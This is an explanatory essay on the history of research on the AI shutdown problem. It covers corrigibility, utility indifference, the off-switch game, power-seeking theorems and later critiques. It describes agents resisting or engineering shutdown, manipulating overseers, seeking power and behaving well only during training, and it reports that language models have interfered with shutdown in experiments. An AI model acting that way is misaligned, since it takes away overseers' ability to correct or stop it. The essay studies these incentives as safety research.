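# How the 2018–2022 theories of agent incentives shaped later research on AI shutdown

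## The shutdown problem and what was proved about it before 2018

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that shuts down when told to, neither prevents nor causes that instruction, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This wording follows *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024), a philosopher's treatment of a question that computer scientists had raised about a decade earlier. The problem hardly exists for some systems, such as Thornley's example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has no information about the people who could stop it and no way to interfere with them. It arises for agents that have both the information and the ability to interfere, because an agent with almost any goal will usually achieve more of it by staying on.

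Researchers began to study the shutdown problem formally between 2010 and 2016, mostly at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and the University of California, Berkeley. Two general theories of agents' incentives followed between 2018 and 2022, and since 2023 researchers have returned to shutdown with new theorems, agent designs and experiments. How much of the new work descends from the old is partly a historical question and partly a technical one, because two results that sound alike may rest on different premises.

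### Expected utility and Markov decision processes

Most of this literature describes an agent by a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. When an action's outcome is uncertain, its expected utility is the sum of the possible outcomes' utilities, each weighted by the outcome's probability. An expected utility maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility. For example, an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4 has an expected utility of 6 − 4 = 2. The scale is arbitrary, so doubling every utility or adding 5 to all of them changes no choice. This causes a problem when a designer writes one utility function for normal work and another for shutting down, because the designer must then decide how to set the two scales relative to each other.

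A Markov decision process extends such choices over time. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to the next state, and a reward for each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The agent's usual task is to maximise the expected total of its rewards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor below 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Shutdown is a state that the agent cannot leave and that gives no reward, so its value is 0.

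Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility for finishing its task and 0 if it is shut down first. The operators will press the off button with probability 0.5, but the agent can cut that probability to 0.1 by doing something that lowers the value of the finished task to 9. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, and interfering with it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore interfere, even though its reward function contains no term for survival. Stuart Russell summarises the argument by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Stephen Omohundro had made an informal version of it in 2008.

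### The 2015 criteria

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set out to describe an agent without that incentive. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and they asked for at least four things. The agent should tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety devices such as shutdown buttons, or at least report that they have broken. And it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, so any new agents it creates must also be corrigible.

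They did not think that penalties could solve the problem. An agent that gains from misleading people, and is penalized for "deception", has reason to look for ways of misleading them that the definition does not cover. They argued that even if the agent finds none, its designers have still built a system that searches for them. They compared such a penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

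Corrigibility in this sense was too loose to prove anything about, so they shrank it to a single button. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a normal utility function, which is their first and possibly faulty attempt to write down their goals, and a shutdown utility function that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into one function that meets five conditions:

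1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It gives no incentive to cause the press.
4. It gives an incentive to build subagents and successors only in so far as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the agent maximises the normal utility function.

Thornley's three-part definition keeps everything here except the fourth condition, which he counts, together with repairing the button, as part of corrigibility. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) instead ties the requirements to specified circumstances, replaces the button with a request of any kind, and drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, since encouraging shutdown may be desirable in an agent whose actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Papers on "the shutdown problem" therefore don't always address the same requirements, and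 a proof that one version is solvable may not show that another is.

### Utility indifference

The obvious way to combine the two functions is to use the normal one if nobody presses the button and give a fixed payoff for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will give up some utility to prevent a press if the payoff is too low, and to cause one if it is too high. In the example above, blocking the button is worthwhile whenever the shutdown payoff is below 7.75. An action that lowers the agent's utility by 1 and raises the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.9 becomes worthwhile once the payoff exceeds 10.25. Between those two values the agent leaves the button alone. This range narrows as the utility lost to manipulation falls, and when nothing is lost, only a payoff of exactly 10 removes the incentive to manipulate. An agent with too high a payoff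 and no access to its own button might deliberately do harm so that people press it.

A fixed payoff of 10 would soon be the wrong amount. If an agent starts out indifferent between shutting down and continuing, then wins the lottery, it expects more from continuing than before and again has a reason to resist shutdown. The compensation has to change with the agent's expectations, so Soares and colleagues used an idea from their co-author Stuart Armstrong.

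In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI system in a building wired with explosives and a guard with a finger on the detonator. A clever system would disarm the guard before defecting. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, disarming the guard would be wasted effort. For an event with two possible results, Armstrong's method adds a constant to the utilities under one result so that both have the same expected utility. He proved that an agent with the adjusted function is indifferent to the event's probability. A large part of the method's appeal was that it can be applied without understanding the original utility function.

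In the button model, write *N* for normal utility, *S* for shutdown utility and *a* for the agent's first action. The combined function is

U = N if nobody presses the button,
U = S + f(a) if somebody does,

with the correction

f(a) = E[N | not pressed; a] − E[S | pressed; a].

Here E[N | not pressed; a] is the expected normal utility after action *a*, given that the button is not pressed. If continuing has a utility of 10 and shutdown has a utility of 0, the correction is 10 − 0 = 10. With this correction, the agent gets 10 for leaving the button alone, whether or not it is pressed. Blocking the button lowers the utility of continuing by 1, to 9. The correction also falls to 9, so the agent would get 9 either way and therefore leaves the button alone.

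Soares and colleagues proved two things in favour of this design. After a press, the agent shuts down, because the correction depends only on the first action and so cannot affect the choice of the last one. Before a press, the agent will not accept any loss of normal utility just to change the probability of the press. It behaves exactly like an agent that maximises normal utility and assigns the press a probability of zero.

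That last property is also why the method fails. Suppose the agent is writing control software for construction machinery, and its normal utility is 9.99 if the software halts on command and 10 if it does not. Suppose too that a shutdown with machines still running would score −1,000 on the shutdown function. If the software does not halt on command, the correction is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so the agent expects 10 whether or not it is shut down. If the software does halt, the agent expects 9.99, so it chooses the version that does not. Soares and colleagues proved that any gain in normal utility, however small, outweighs any loss in shutdown utility, however large. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) later described this as a proof that their designs fail the fourth condition. The same reasoning applies to the shutdown device itself. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt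 review these methods and point out that such an agent need not have any incentive to preserve equipment that only matters during shutdown, or to make sure that the instruction it receives is the correct one.

In the other known failure, the agent arranges to be shut down after bad news. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so that simply watching the toss is worth 5. The agent can also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so expected normal utility given no press is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after a press as well. Building the arm is therefore worth 10, and the agent builds it. The correction removes any reason to change the probability of a press, but the agent still has a reason to change the circumstances in which a press happens. If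 such an agent foresaw that people would shut it down after what it rates as very good news, it would have an incentive to change those people.

Armstrong's original setting partly explains why he did not run into this. He recommended an event like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant, and one of his proofs assumes that the event is independent of everything before it. A button controlled by someone who is watching the agent has neither property. He also warned that a self-improving system would require "great care", a concern close to the problem of successors.

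Researchers soon proposed fixes, but none was complete. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) described an "indifferent" agent that has no motive to manipulate how it acquires its values. Soares and colleagues, who knew the work before publication, thought this version avoided the problem of successors but still led agents to act on false beliefs and so take bad gambles. They suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem, by asking what would happen if the button were set to "pressed" instead of conditioning on someone having pressed it. Jessica Taylor developed a method of this kind, called causal indifference, in 2016. According to Carey and Everitt, it gives agents a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building successors that disobey, but no reason to keep the human properly informed.

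The timing of the compensation also matters. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey examined a naive version that computes the compensation only after the agent reaches the state with the button, and found that it can leave the agent with an incentive to avoid that state.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, extended these methods to decision processes in which the agent sees only part of the state. Their main example is a robot that checks ages at a concert door and later serves drinks to anyone with a wristband. It gives everybody a wristband because that brings more reward at the bar. They distinguished three aims that earlier papers had conflated: making rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to manipulate it, switching smoothly from one reward function to another, and "effective disbelief",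 in which the agent acts as if an event could never happen. Soares and colleagues had found effective disbelief as an awkward by-product of their method, but Armstrong and O'Rourke treated it as a design goal.

In related work on learning, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) called an agent safely interruptible if repeated interruptions do not stop it from learning to act as it would if it were never going to be interrupted again. The paper proved that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, has this property under certain conditions, and that Sarsa, a similar algorithm, lacks it but can gain it with a simple change.

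### The off-switch game

All these methods start from an agent with a settled utility function and then remove its incentive to influence the button. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts instead from an agent that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing what that utility is. The machine moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which has utility 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the machine off.

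For example, an action might, as far as the machine knows, be worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Only the human can tell which value is correct.

| Machine's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a rational human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

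Waiting wins by 4 over the next best choice. In general, if *U* is the unknown utility of the action and the human is rational, the value of waiting is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The paper also expresses this quantity as the smaller of two terms: the expected gain from good actions, which the machine would lose by switching itself off, and the expected harm from bad actions, which it would risk by going ahead. In this example, the quantity is min(6, 4) = 4. Neither term can be negative, so waiting for a rational human is never worse than acting or switching off immediately. Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. This follows from the theorem that free information never has negative value, because the human's decision gives the machine information about whether the action is good.

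The result depends on both of its assumptions. If the machine is certain that the action is worth 10 and the human stops it by mistake one time in ten, waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 10. If the machine is uncertain, waiting can still be better when the human makes mistakes, but only up to a limit. Suppose the human in the table judges correctly with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6*q* − 4(1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 4, which is better than acting at once only if *q* is above 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach.

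For a machine whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derived

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C),

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is its slope, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions track the real stakes. The second is what the machine would expect to lose if the presses were random, like lightning strikes. With a human who presses at random, waiting is never better than the best alternative, and the authors compared that case to the indifference results.

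Designers cannot rely on making the machine more uncertain, because too much uncertainty makes it less useful. In the simulations in *The Off-Switch Game*, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more as the number of available actions grew. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removed the assumptions about normal distributions and particular kinds of human error, and showed that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics of its beliefs.

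Soares and colleagues had objected to this general approach a year before the game appeared. They described a system that is unsure what satisfies people but is programmed to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain about what satisfies people and not about whether its instruction is mistaken. Carey's 2017 paper raised a related objection to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider framework behind the game, in which a machine assists a human whose goals it must infer. Such a machine may ignore instructions if its prior beliefs are inaccurate. In the game, the human's decision is the only source of information about the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a machine with another source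 might disable the switch, consult that source and then choose what to do without the human.

### Citation, use, rederivation and oversight

The theorems proved by the end of 2017 were about particular designs and games. The two lines of research that followed were meant to be more general. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved power-seeking theorems, which give conditions under which most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and this often means avoiding shutdown. Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues developed causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, chance events and utilities that show whether an agent could gain by influencing a given variable.

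A later paper can relate to these results in several easily confused ways. It may cite a result without needing it. It may use a result by building on its definitions or applying one of its lemmas in a proof. It may rederive a result, with or without credit, by proving something the result already implied. Or it may overlook a result that bears directly on its own claims.

Carey and Everitt's paper relies on some of the work it cites more than the rest. Its introduction cites Turner and colleagues' 2021 theorems, along with Omohundro, for the claim that some AI systems may have an incentive to retain their objectives, but none of the paper's propositions depend on those theorems. All of its definitions, however, are written in the causal framework of Everitt and colleagues. The paper makes the strongest use of Soares and colleagues, taking one of their results as a lemma in its proof about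 utility indifference. The lemma is labelled "Thm. 3", but its content matches Theorems 4 and 5 in the version on MIRI's website, so it is safer to compare the statements than the labels. Nayebi (2026) similarly reuses a definition, paraphrasing the five conditions from 2015, with credit, as his Definition 1.

Rederiving an earlier result is not necessarily a fault. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves for a new model that a machine facing a fully rational human never disables its off switch, and acknowledges that the original paper had already shown this. To show that a result is a rederivation, one has to check that the old premises cover the new case. If the new theorem applies to a wider class of agents, it is a generalisation, even when its conclusion sounds the same.

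The claim that a later paper overlooked an earlier result needs the most evidence. A missing reference is not enough, because the earlier result must also apply: its assumptions must hold in the later setting, or its counterexample must defeat the later proposal. Nor does a reference prove that the later work depends on the earlier one. Thornley has a footnote listing a dozen works on the shutdown problem, including papers by Turner and colleagues and by Carey and Everitt. The footnote shows that he knew of these works, but not whether any of his proofs depends on them.

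There are also general reasons to doubt that a citation alone shows influence. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 authors from many fields how much particular references had influenced the research choices in their papers. The respondents rated 54% of 17,154 references as having minor or very minor influence, with "very minor" meaning that the paper would have been very similar without the reference. They had learned of about 42% only after the early stage of design and data collection, too late to shape the basic plan. A review of earlier research, *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), includes one study in which "general background" was the most common reason for citing, at 37%.

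These figures rest on authors' own judgments and do not come from AI safety in particular, so they give a starting presumption but do not settle the question for any single paper. The presumption is also weaker for highly cited works. Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated the chance of major influence at about 6% for a reference with one citation and 16% for a reference with a thousand. Influence without citation is harder to measure, and it is a real possibility in this field because some early work on shutdown, including Taylor's causal indifference, appeared as posts on internet forums.

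## Theorems that most goals favour keeping options open

The argument that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead concerns one agent with one goal. Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued more broadly that some means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for so many ends that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. This claim is now known as instrumental convergence. Critics replied that it projects human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied the question mathematically, using Markov decision processes. They fixed an environment, varied the reward function and examined what the optimal policies, or rules that give an action for each state, had in common. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour keeping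 options open.

### Power as average achievement

Turner and colleagues understood power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measured the power of a state *s* by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here *R* is a reward function drawn from a chosen distribution, γ is the discount factor, and V*(s, γ) is the highest expected total discounted reward the agent can get from *s* under *R*. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in *s*, which the agent cannot control. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

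Suppose an agent can take one of two actions. One shuts it down. The other leads to a corridor with three doors, each opening into a room where the agent can stay for good. Each state has an independent random reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The shutdown state's reward is 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. From the corridor, the agent can choose the room with the highest reward, which is 3/4 on average, so the corridor's power is 3/4.

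Shutdown can have any reward in this model, including the highest, whereas the examples in the previous section fixed its value at 0. The measure of power also depends on the chosen distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in it rewarded only the shutdown state, shutdown would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to state that the corridor has more power in general.

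### What "most reward functions" means

They compared each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to the states in a different order. The set of all these permutations is the reward function's orbit. Rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 0 can be assigned to the shutdown state and the three rooms in 24 ways. In the table, the corridor gives no reward, and reaching a room takes one step longer than shutting down.

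| Reward for shutdown | Best room | Permutations | Best choice if γ is near 1 | Best choice if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 6 | Shut down | Shut down |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Continue | Shut down |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | Continue | Continue |
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Continue | Continue |

With γ near 1, shutdown is optimal in 6 of the 24 permutations, or a quarter. The formal orbit also permutes the rewards of the fork and the corridor, but those rewards stop mattering as γ approaches 1, so the share is still a quarter.

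The proof works by swapping rewards. If shutdown is best under a reward function, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the rooms gives that room the highest reward, so continuing becomes best. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many permutations favour continuing as favour shutdown. In the 2021 theorems, "most" means only that, within the orbit of every reward function, at least as many permutations strictly favour one option as strictly favour the other. The count gives every permutation the same weight, though Turner and colleagues noted in a footnote that some may be likelier than others in practice.

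The swap depends on a symmetry in the environment. After shutting down, the agent can only remain in one state forever, and its options after continuing must include a copy of this. For a theorem that holds at every discount factor, the copy has to match step by step, and Turner and colleagues call such symmetries hard to satisfy. The example lacks such a symmetry because the rooms are one step further away than shutdown. This delay matters more to an impatient agent. Shutdown is optimal in 12 of the 24 permutations at γ = 0.5 and in 18 at γ = 0.2.

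Their most widely applicable results therefore concern γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward per step and ignores any reward it collects along the way. Only the states or cycles in which it could spend the rest of time then need to match. They proved that such agents tend not to end up in any particular state where they would stay for good. This applies equally to a robot idling at one spot in a room. Shutdown differs because the agent cannot leave it, so an agent that tends not to end up there must also tend not to enter it. In their example, Pac-Man can reach thousands of outcomes by avoiding the nearest ghost and only one by running into it. They left extending this result to discount factors just below 1 for later work.

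Turner and colleagues gave a counterexample to the idea that optimal policies seek power by definition. In a small environment, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Power is an average over goals, so a few goals that gain a great deal from a state can raise its power even if most goals are better served by going elsewhere. Proving that an action leads to more power therefore doesn't prove that most goals favour it, and each claim needs its own proof.

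### Beyond optimal policies

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. It considered any decision procedure with adjustable parameters, which might be a utility function, the reward function used in training or just a number. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its parameters lead it to choose from the first set, permuting them makes it choose from the second. An optimal agent is retargetable, and so is a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and lets Pac-Man die only if the number is 1. A procedure that chooses death whatever its parameters is not retargetable.

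They also answered a question the 2021 paper had left open, whether having many such swaps makes the tendency stronger. Suppose *n* different permutations each redirect the procedure, all produce allowed parameters, and no two ever produce the same result. Then every orbit contains at least *n* times as many settings that lead to the second set of outcomes as to the first. The corridor has three rooms, so *n* is 3, and the theorem gives the ratio of 18 to 6 in the table. The earlier theorem is the special case in which *n* is 1.

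A procedure must be fairly capable to be retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a player explores a temple. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards cannot make it leave. An algorithm that can explore a few rooms will stay in the first room for the key if keys are worth more than swords, and leave to get the sword if the two rewards are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

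In the same game, the result depends on whether one permutes actions or final outcomes. At the start the player has five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. A procedure that rewards the actions themselves will choose one of the other four under most permutations. If climbing down were the only way to survive, the player would usually die under this procedure but usually live under one that rewards final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli list three cases in which their results don't apply or give no cause for concern: the system shares human interests, it is not retargetable, or it is retargetable only over actions.

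### Goals compatible with training

Developers do not pick reward functions at random, and training favours some goals over others. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked whether the counting argument still works after training has ruled out some goals. They call a reward function training-compatible if the trained agent's actions are optimal for it in every state visited during training. In the video game CoinRun, developers trained an agent on levels with a coin at the far end. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end of the level both fit that training. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

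Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state where it can either shut down or continue. They assume that no state it can reach from there appeared in training, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent gets the reward for shutdown only once. Let *S* be that reward, *r* the reward of some state *c* to which the agent can keep returning, and *V* the expected number of visits to *c*, with later visits discounted. *V* grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so it exceeds 1 once γ is high enough. The proof then has four steps:

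1. Suppose shutting down is best. Then *S* is at least *rV*, and since *V* is above 1, *S* is greater than *r*.
2. Swap the two rewards. Returning to *c* again and again is now worth *SV*, while shutting down is worth only *r*, so shutting down is no longer best.
3. The swap changes only the rewards of states outside training, so the new reward function is still training-compatible.
4. Swaps with different states give different reward functions. If *n* states qualify, at least *n* training-compatible goals avoid shutdown for each one that accepts it, a share of at least n/(n + 1).

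For example, take γ = 0.9, a reward of 5 for shutdown and a reward of 0.4 for a state one step away where the agent can stay. *V* is then 10, so shutting down is worth 5 and staying is worth 4. Swapping the two rewards makes shutting down worth 0.4 and staying worth 50.

The discount factor determines how many states qualify. At γ = 0.9, a state where the agent can stay permanently qualifies if it is at most 22 steps away. At γ = 0.5, it must be the next state. With three qualifying states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least 75% of the goals, and with 99 it does so under at least 99%.

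The proof depends on shutdown giving its reward only once, whereas Turner and colleagues let the shutdown state give its reward at every step. Under their rule, suppose the reward is 5 for shutdown and 4 for a state that the agent can visit only every other step, with no reward on the steps in between. Shutdown is better by an average of 5 to 2 per step, and it is still better after the two rewards are swapped, by 4 to 2.5. The two papers reach similar conclusions about shutdown from different assumptions about how often it gives a reward.

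Krakovna and Kramar take the first four of their nine definitions from Turner and Tadepalli and use Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem as their Theorem 1. Krakovna and Kramar add the other five definitions and a proof that the theorem's conditions hold for training-compatible goals.

### From the theorems to a trained system

To predict from these results that a particular trained system will avoid shutdown, one needs several further premises:

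1. The system pursues a goal, or at least is retargetable over outcomes.
2. Training is about as likely to produce a goal as to produce the same goal with some rewards swapped.
3. Shutdown counts as one outcome, and there are many alternatives whose values can differ independently.
4. The system gives enough weight to the distant future.
5. It is able to avoid shutdown, and the cost of doing so is not too high.

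Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes one chapter as extending the theory from optimal policies to "learned, real-world policies". But in an essay from the same year, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that reward is best understood as something that changes a network during training, and that the trained network need not seek reward in new situations. Turner and Tadepalli cite the essay in a footnote, adding that they speak of reward functions "somewhat loosely". Their theorem avoids part of the problem, because a system can be retargetable without maximising anything. But they did not prove that advanced training methods are retargetable in the relevant way, and they call their argument for it speculation. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, and list this first among the assumptions they would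 like others to examine.

The premise about equal likelihood has drawn the most direct criticism. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad argues that this premise is implausible for current systems. A person who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time knows not to steal it, and the many other bad things they could do with a snake don't make them more likely to steal it. Similarly, a language model that has learned what theft is and that it is wrong can apply this to animals that never appeared in its training. Krakovna and Kramar's model rules out such learning because it lets the rewards of unvisited states take any values. Thorstad adds in a footnote that with infinitely many possible reward functions, "equally likely" has no clear meaning until someone specifies how to measure them.

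This objection defeats the assumption as Krakovna and Kramar state it, but a weaker assumption can still support the conclusion. If training makes a goal that accepts shutdown at most *w* times as likely as each of the *n* goals produced by swapping, the chance that the agent avoids shutdown is at least n/(n + w). With 99 qualifying states, this lower bound stays above one half until *w* reaches 99. But Thorstad has a good argument that *w* could be very large, because if a system learns to stop when people ask it to, that lesson applies to all the unvisited states at once.

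CoinRun is evidence for both sides. The agent learned a goal that its developers had not intended, which is what Krakovna and Kramar worry about. But that goal was one of two simple goals that fitted the training, and was nothing like a random assignment of rewards to unfamiliar states. Krakovna and Kramar first describe a goal in terms of features that the agent represents internally, such as the coin, but then replace it with a list of rewards "for simplicity", which makes the swaps possible.

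Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a more general version of the same criticism of Turner and colleagues. An agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. The permutations are evidence about its behaviour only if it could easily have ended up with those other values, and the model contains no learning process that would show this. Turner and colleagues anticipated part of the objection, writing that designers usually try to specify a good reward function but that it may be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. In an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) replies that this difficulty does not follow from the theorems and has to be argued for.

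Thorstad also disputes the premise that shutdown is a single outcome. Thorstad's example replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the counting argument implies that most goals favour going there. In the example with three rooms, replacing shutdown with five dream states would make entering Dreamland optimal in 5/8 of the permutations. Either designers can solve the shutdown problem by adding Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent will see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad finds the second answer more plausible, and it implies that counting states is not a reliable guide to what agents will do.

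A defender of the theorems could reply that the outcomes of continuing differ in ways that matter to many goals, while the states of Dreamland do not. This seems right, but it is a claim about which differences matter to a trained system's goals, so it has to come from evidence about the system. Applying Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also requires knowledge of the system, because the theorem gives opposite predictions depending on whether actions or outcomes are rewarded.

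Much less is known about how much trained systems discount the future. The strongest results of 2021 assume no discounting, so a single loss, however large, has no effect on the average reward over unlimited time. Such an agent would accept any one-off loss to avoid shutdown, but a system that values finishing a task this afternoon might not. As for ability, Turner and Tadepalli wrote in 2022 that agents were harmless only because they could not yet learn the complex actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes. Language models have since interfered with shutdown in experiments, which weakens that reassurance.

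Even if all five premises hold, the step from avoiding shutdown to catastrophe would need a separate argument. Thorstad points out that most people would find more money useful, but few would rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other things. Turner and colleagues wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and that they did not yet understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense takes it away from others.

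Another argument for expecting trained systems to seek power does not assume that all goals are equally likely. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with misaligned goals would behave well during training as long as it expected supervisors to penalise anything else. It would therefore earn high reward, and training would reinforce the goals that later lead it to seek power. If this is right, training favours dangerous goals over others. The argument makes strong assumptions of its own, including that the system can tell training from deployment, and the power-seeking theorems neither support nor undermine those assumptions.

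### Gallow and Tarsney on random goals

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a more sceptical conclusion than Turner and colleagues in *Instrumental Divergence*, which asks what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. In Thorstad's summary, such an agent is biased only towards preserving its options, keeping its current goals and leaving less of the future to chance, and none of these is guaranteed. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes Gallow's conclusion that the odds of the agent promoting its own survival are no better than even. Gallow also doubts that taking power from humanity would keep options open, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with.

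Turner and colleagues' result on shutdown is closer to this than it looks, because it requires that staying on lead to a greater number of lasting outcomes than shutting down. If there were one room instead of three, shutdown would be optimal in half the permutations, and their theorem would show no bias towards survival either.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives the best reply to both Gallow and Thorstad. It drops rewards and discounting and considers an agent facing any finite tree of choices and chance events, with a utility for each final outcome. The utility function is random, with weak assumptions about its distribution: swapping the utilities of two outcomes does not change how likely it is, no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. One position gives more power than another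 if it lets the agent bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that the other allows, and more. Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more power. If the extra possibilities extend those of the other position in every direction, the agent chooses the more powerful position with probability 1, and will accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

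Survival is a special case if we also assume that a surviving agent could, by doing nothing, produce the same result as its own destruction. In the example, this means the agent can choose shutdown later with the same outcome. Continuing is then better for three quarters of the permutations and equally good for the rest. If the agent breaks ties at random, it continues with probability 7/8. Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology. Tarsney grants that these first results are mathematically elementary, but answers that they also cover information and survival, and show that agents would give something up to gain power.

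These results cover few real choices, however, because most actions close off some possibilities as they open others. Tarsney tried a more flexible definition, which counts one position as more powerful than another if it contains a relabelled copy of the other. This resembles the symmetry used by Turner and colleagues. Under this definition, the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position, but not always more likely. No definition that makes power useful for most goals can rank every pair of options, so the theory often yields no prediction. Tarsney thinks the theory is more informative about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power.

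Tarsney names Turner and colleagues' paper as the closest precedent and uses the same idea of permutation, but proves the results in a different setting. By the standard of the previous section, this work generalises the earlier theorems in some respects rather than rederiving them. It answers the complaint that those theorems assumed too much about rewards and environments. Thorstad's complaint about training remains unanswered, because Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by treating swapped utilities as equally likely, and developers know something about the goals they train for.

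### Whether *The Veto Variable* repeats the older argument

Clark takes a different route, with no random goals at all. Suppose an agent regards its goal as settled, needs to keep running to achieve it, and sees no benefit in being corrected. If X is how much of the goal it expects to achieve without interference, *v* the probability that people intervene and *L* the expected loss when they do, it expects to achieve

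X − vL.

Anything that lowers *v* raises this amount. The calculation is essentially the same as in the previous section's example of an agent that interferes with its off button.

This part of the paper rederives an earlier idea, and Clark fully credits its sources. Clark writes that the incentive is Omohundro's self-protection and Bostrom's preservation of goals "under a new name", and that the claim is nearly true by definition once its conditions are stated. As formal precedents, Clark cites Thornley's shutdown theorems and a 2016 model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose theorems concern resources. Clark uses the power-seeking theorems only as supporting evidence that such incentives are typical, and the derivation does not rely on them.

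The argument Clark claims as new concerns agents whose goal really is human welfare. Such an agent can't achieve its goal by destroying humanity, but it might still gain by manipulating the few overseers who can stop it. If the goal adds up everyone's welfare and the manipulation harms only the overseers, the harm barely reduces the total. On Clark's simplest assumptions, the harm deters the agent only if the overseers' share of the population is at least as large as the share of the goal that manipulating them would recover. If manipulation would recover 1% of the goal, at least 1% of the population would have to be overseers. The argument fails for goals that forbid manipulation, and for theories of welfare on which being governed without accountability harms everybody.

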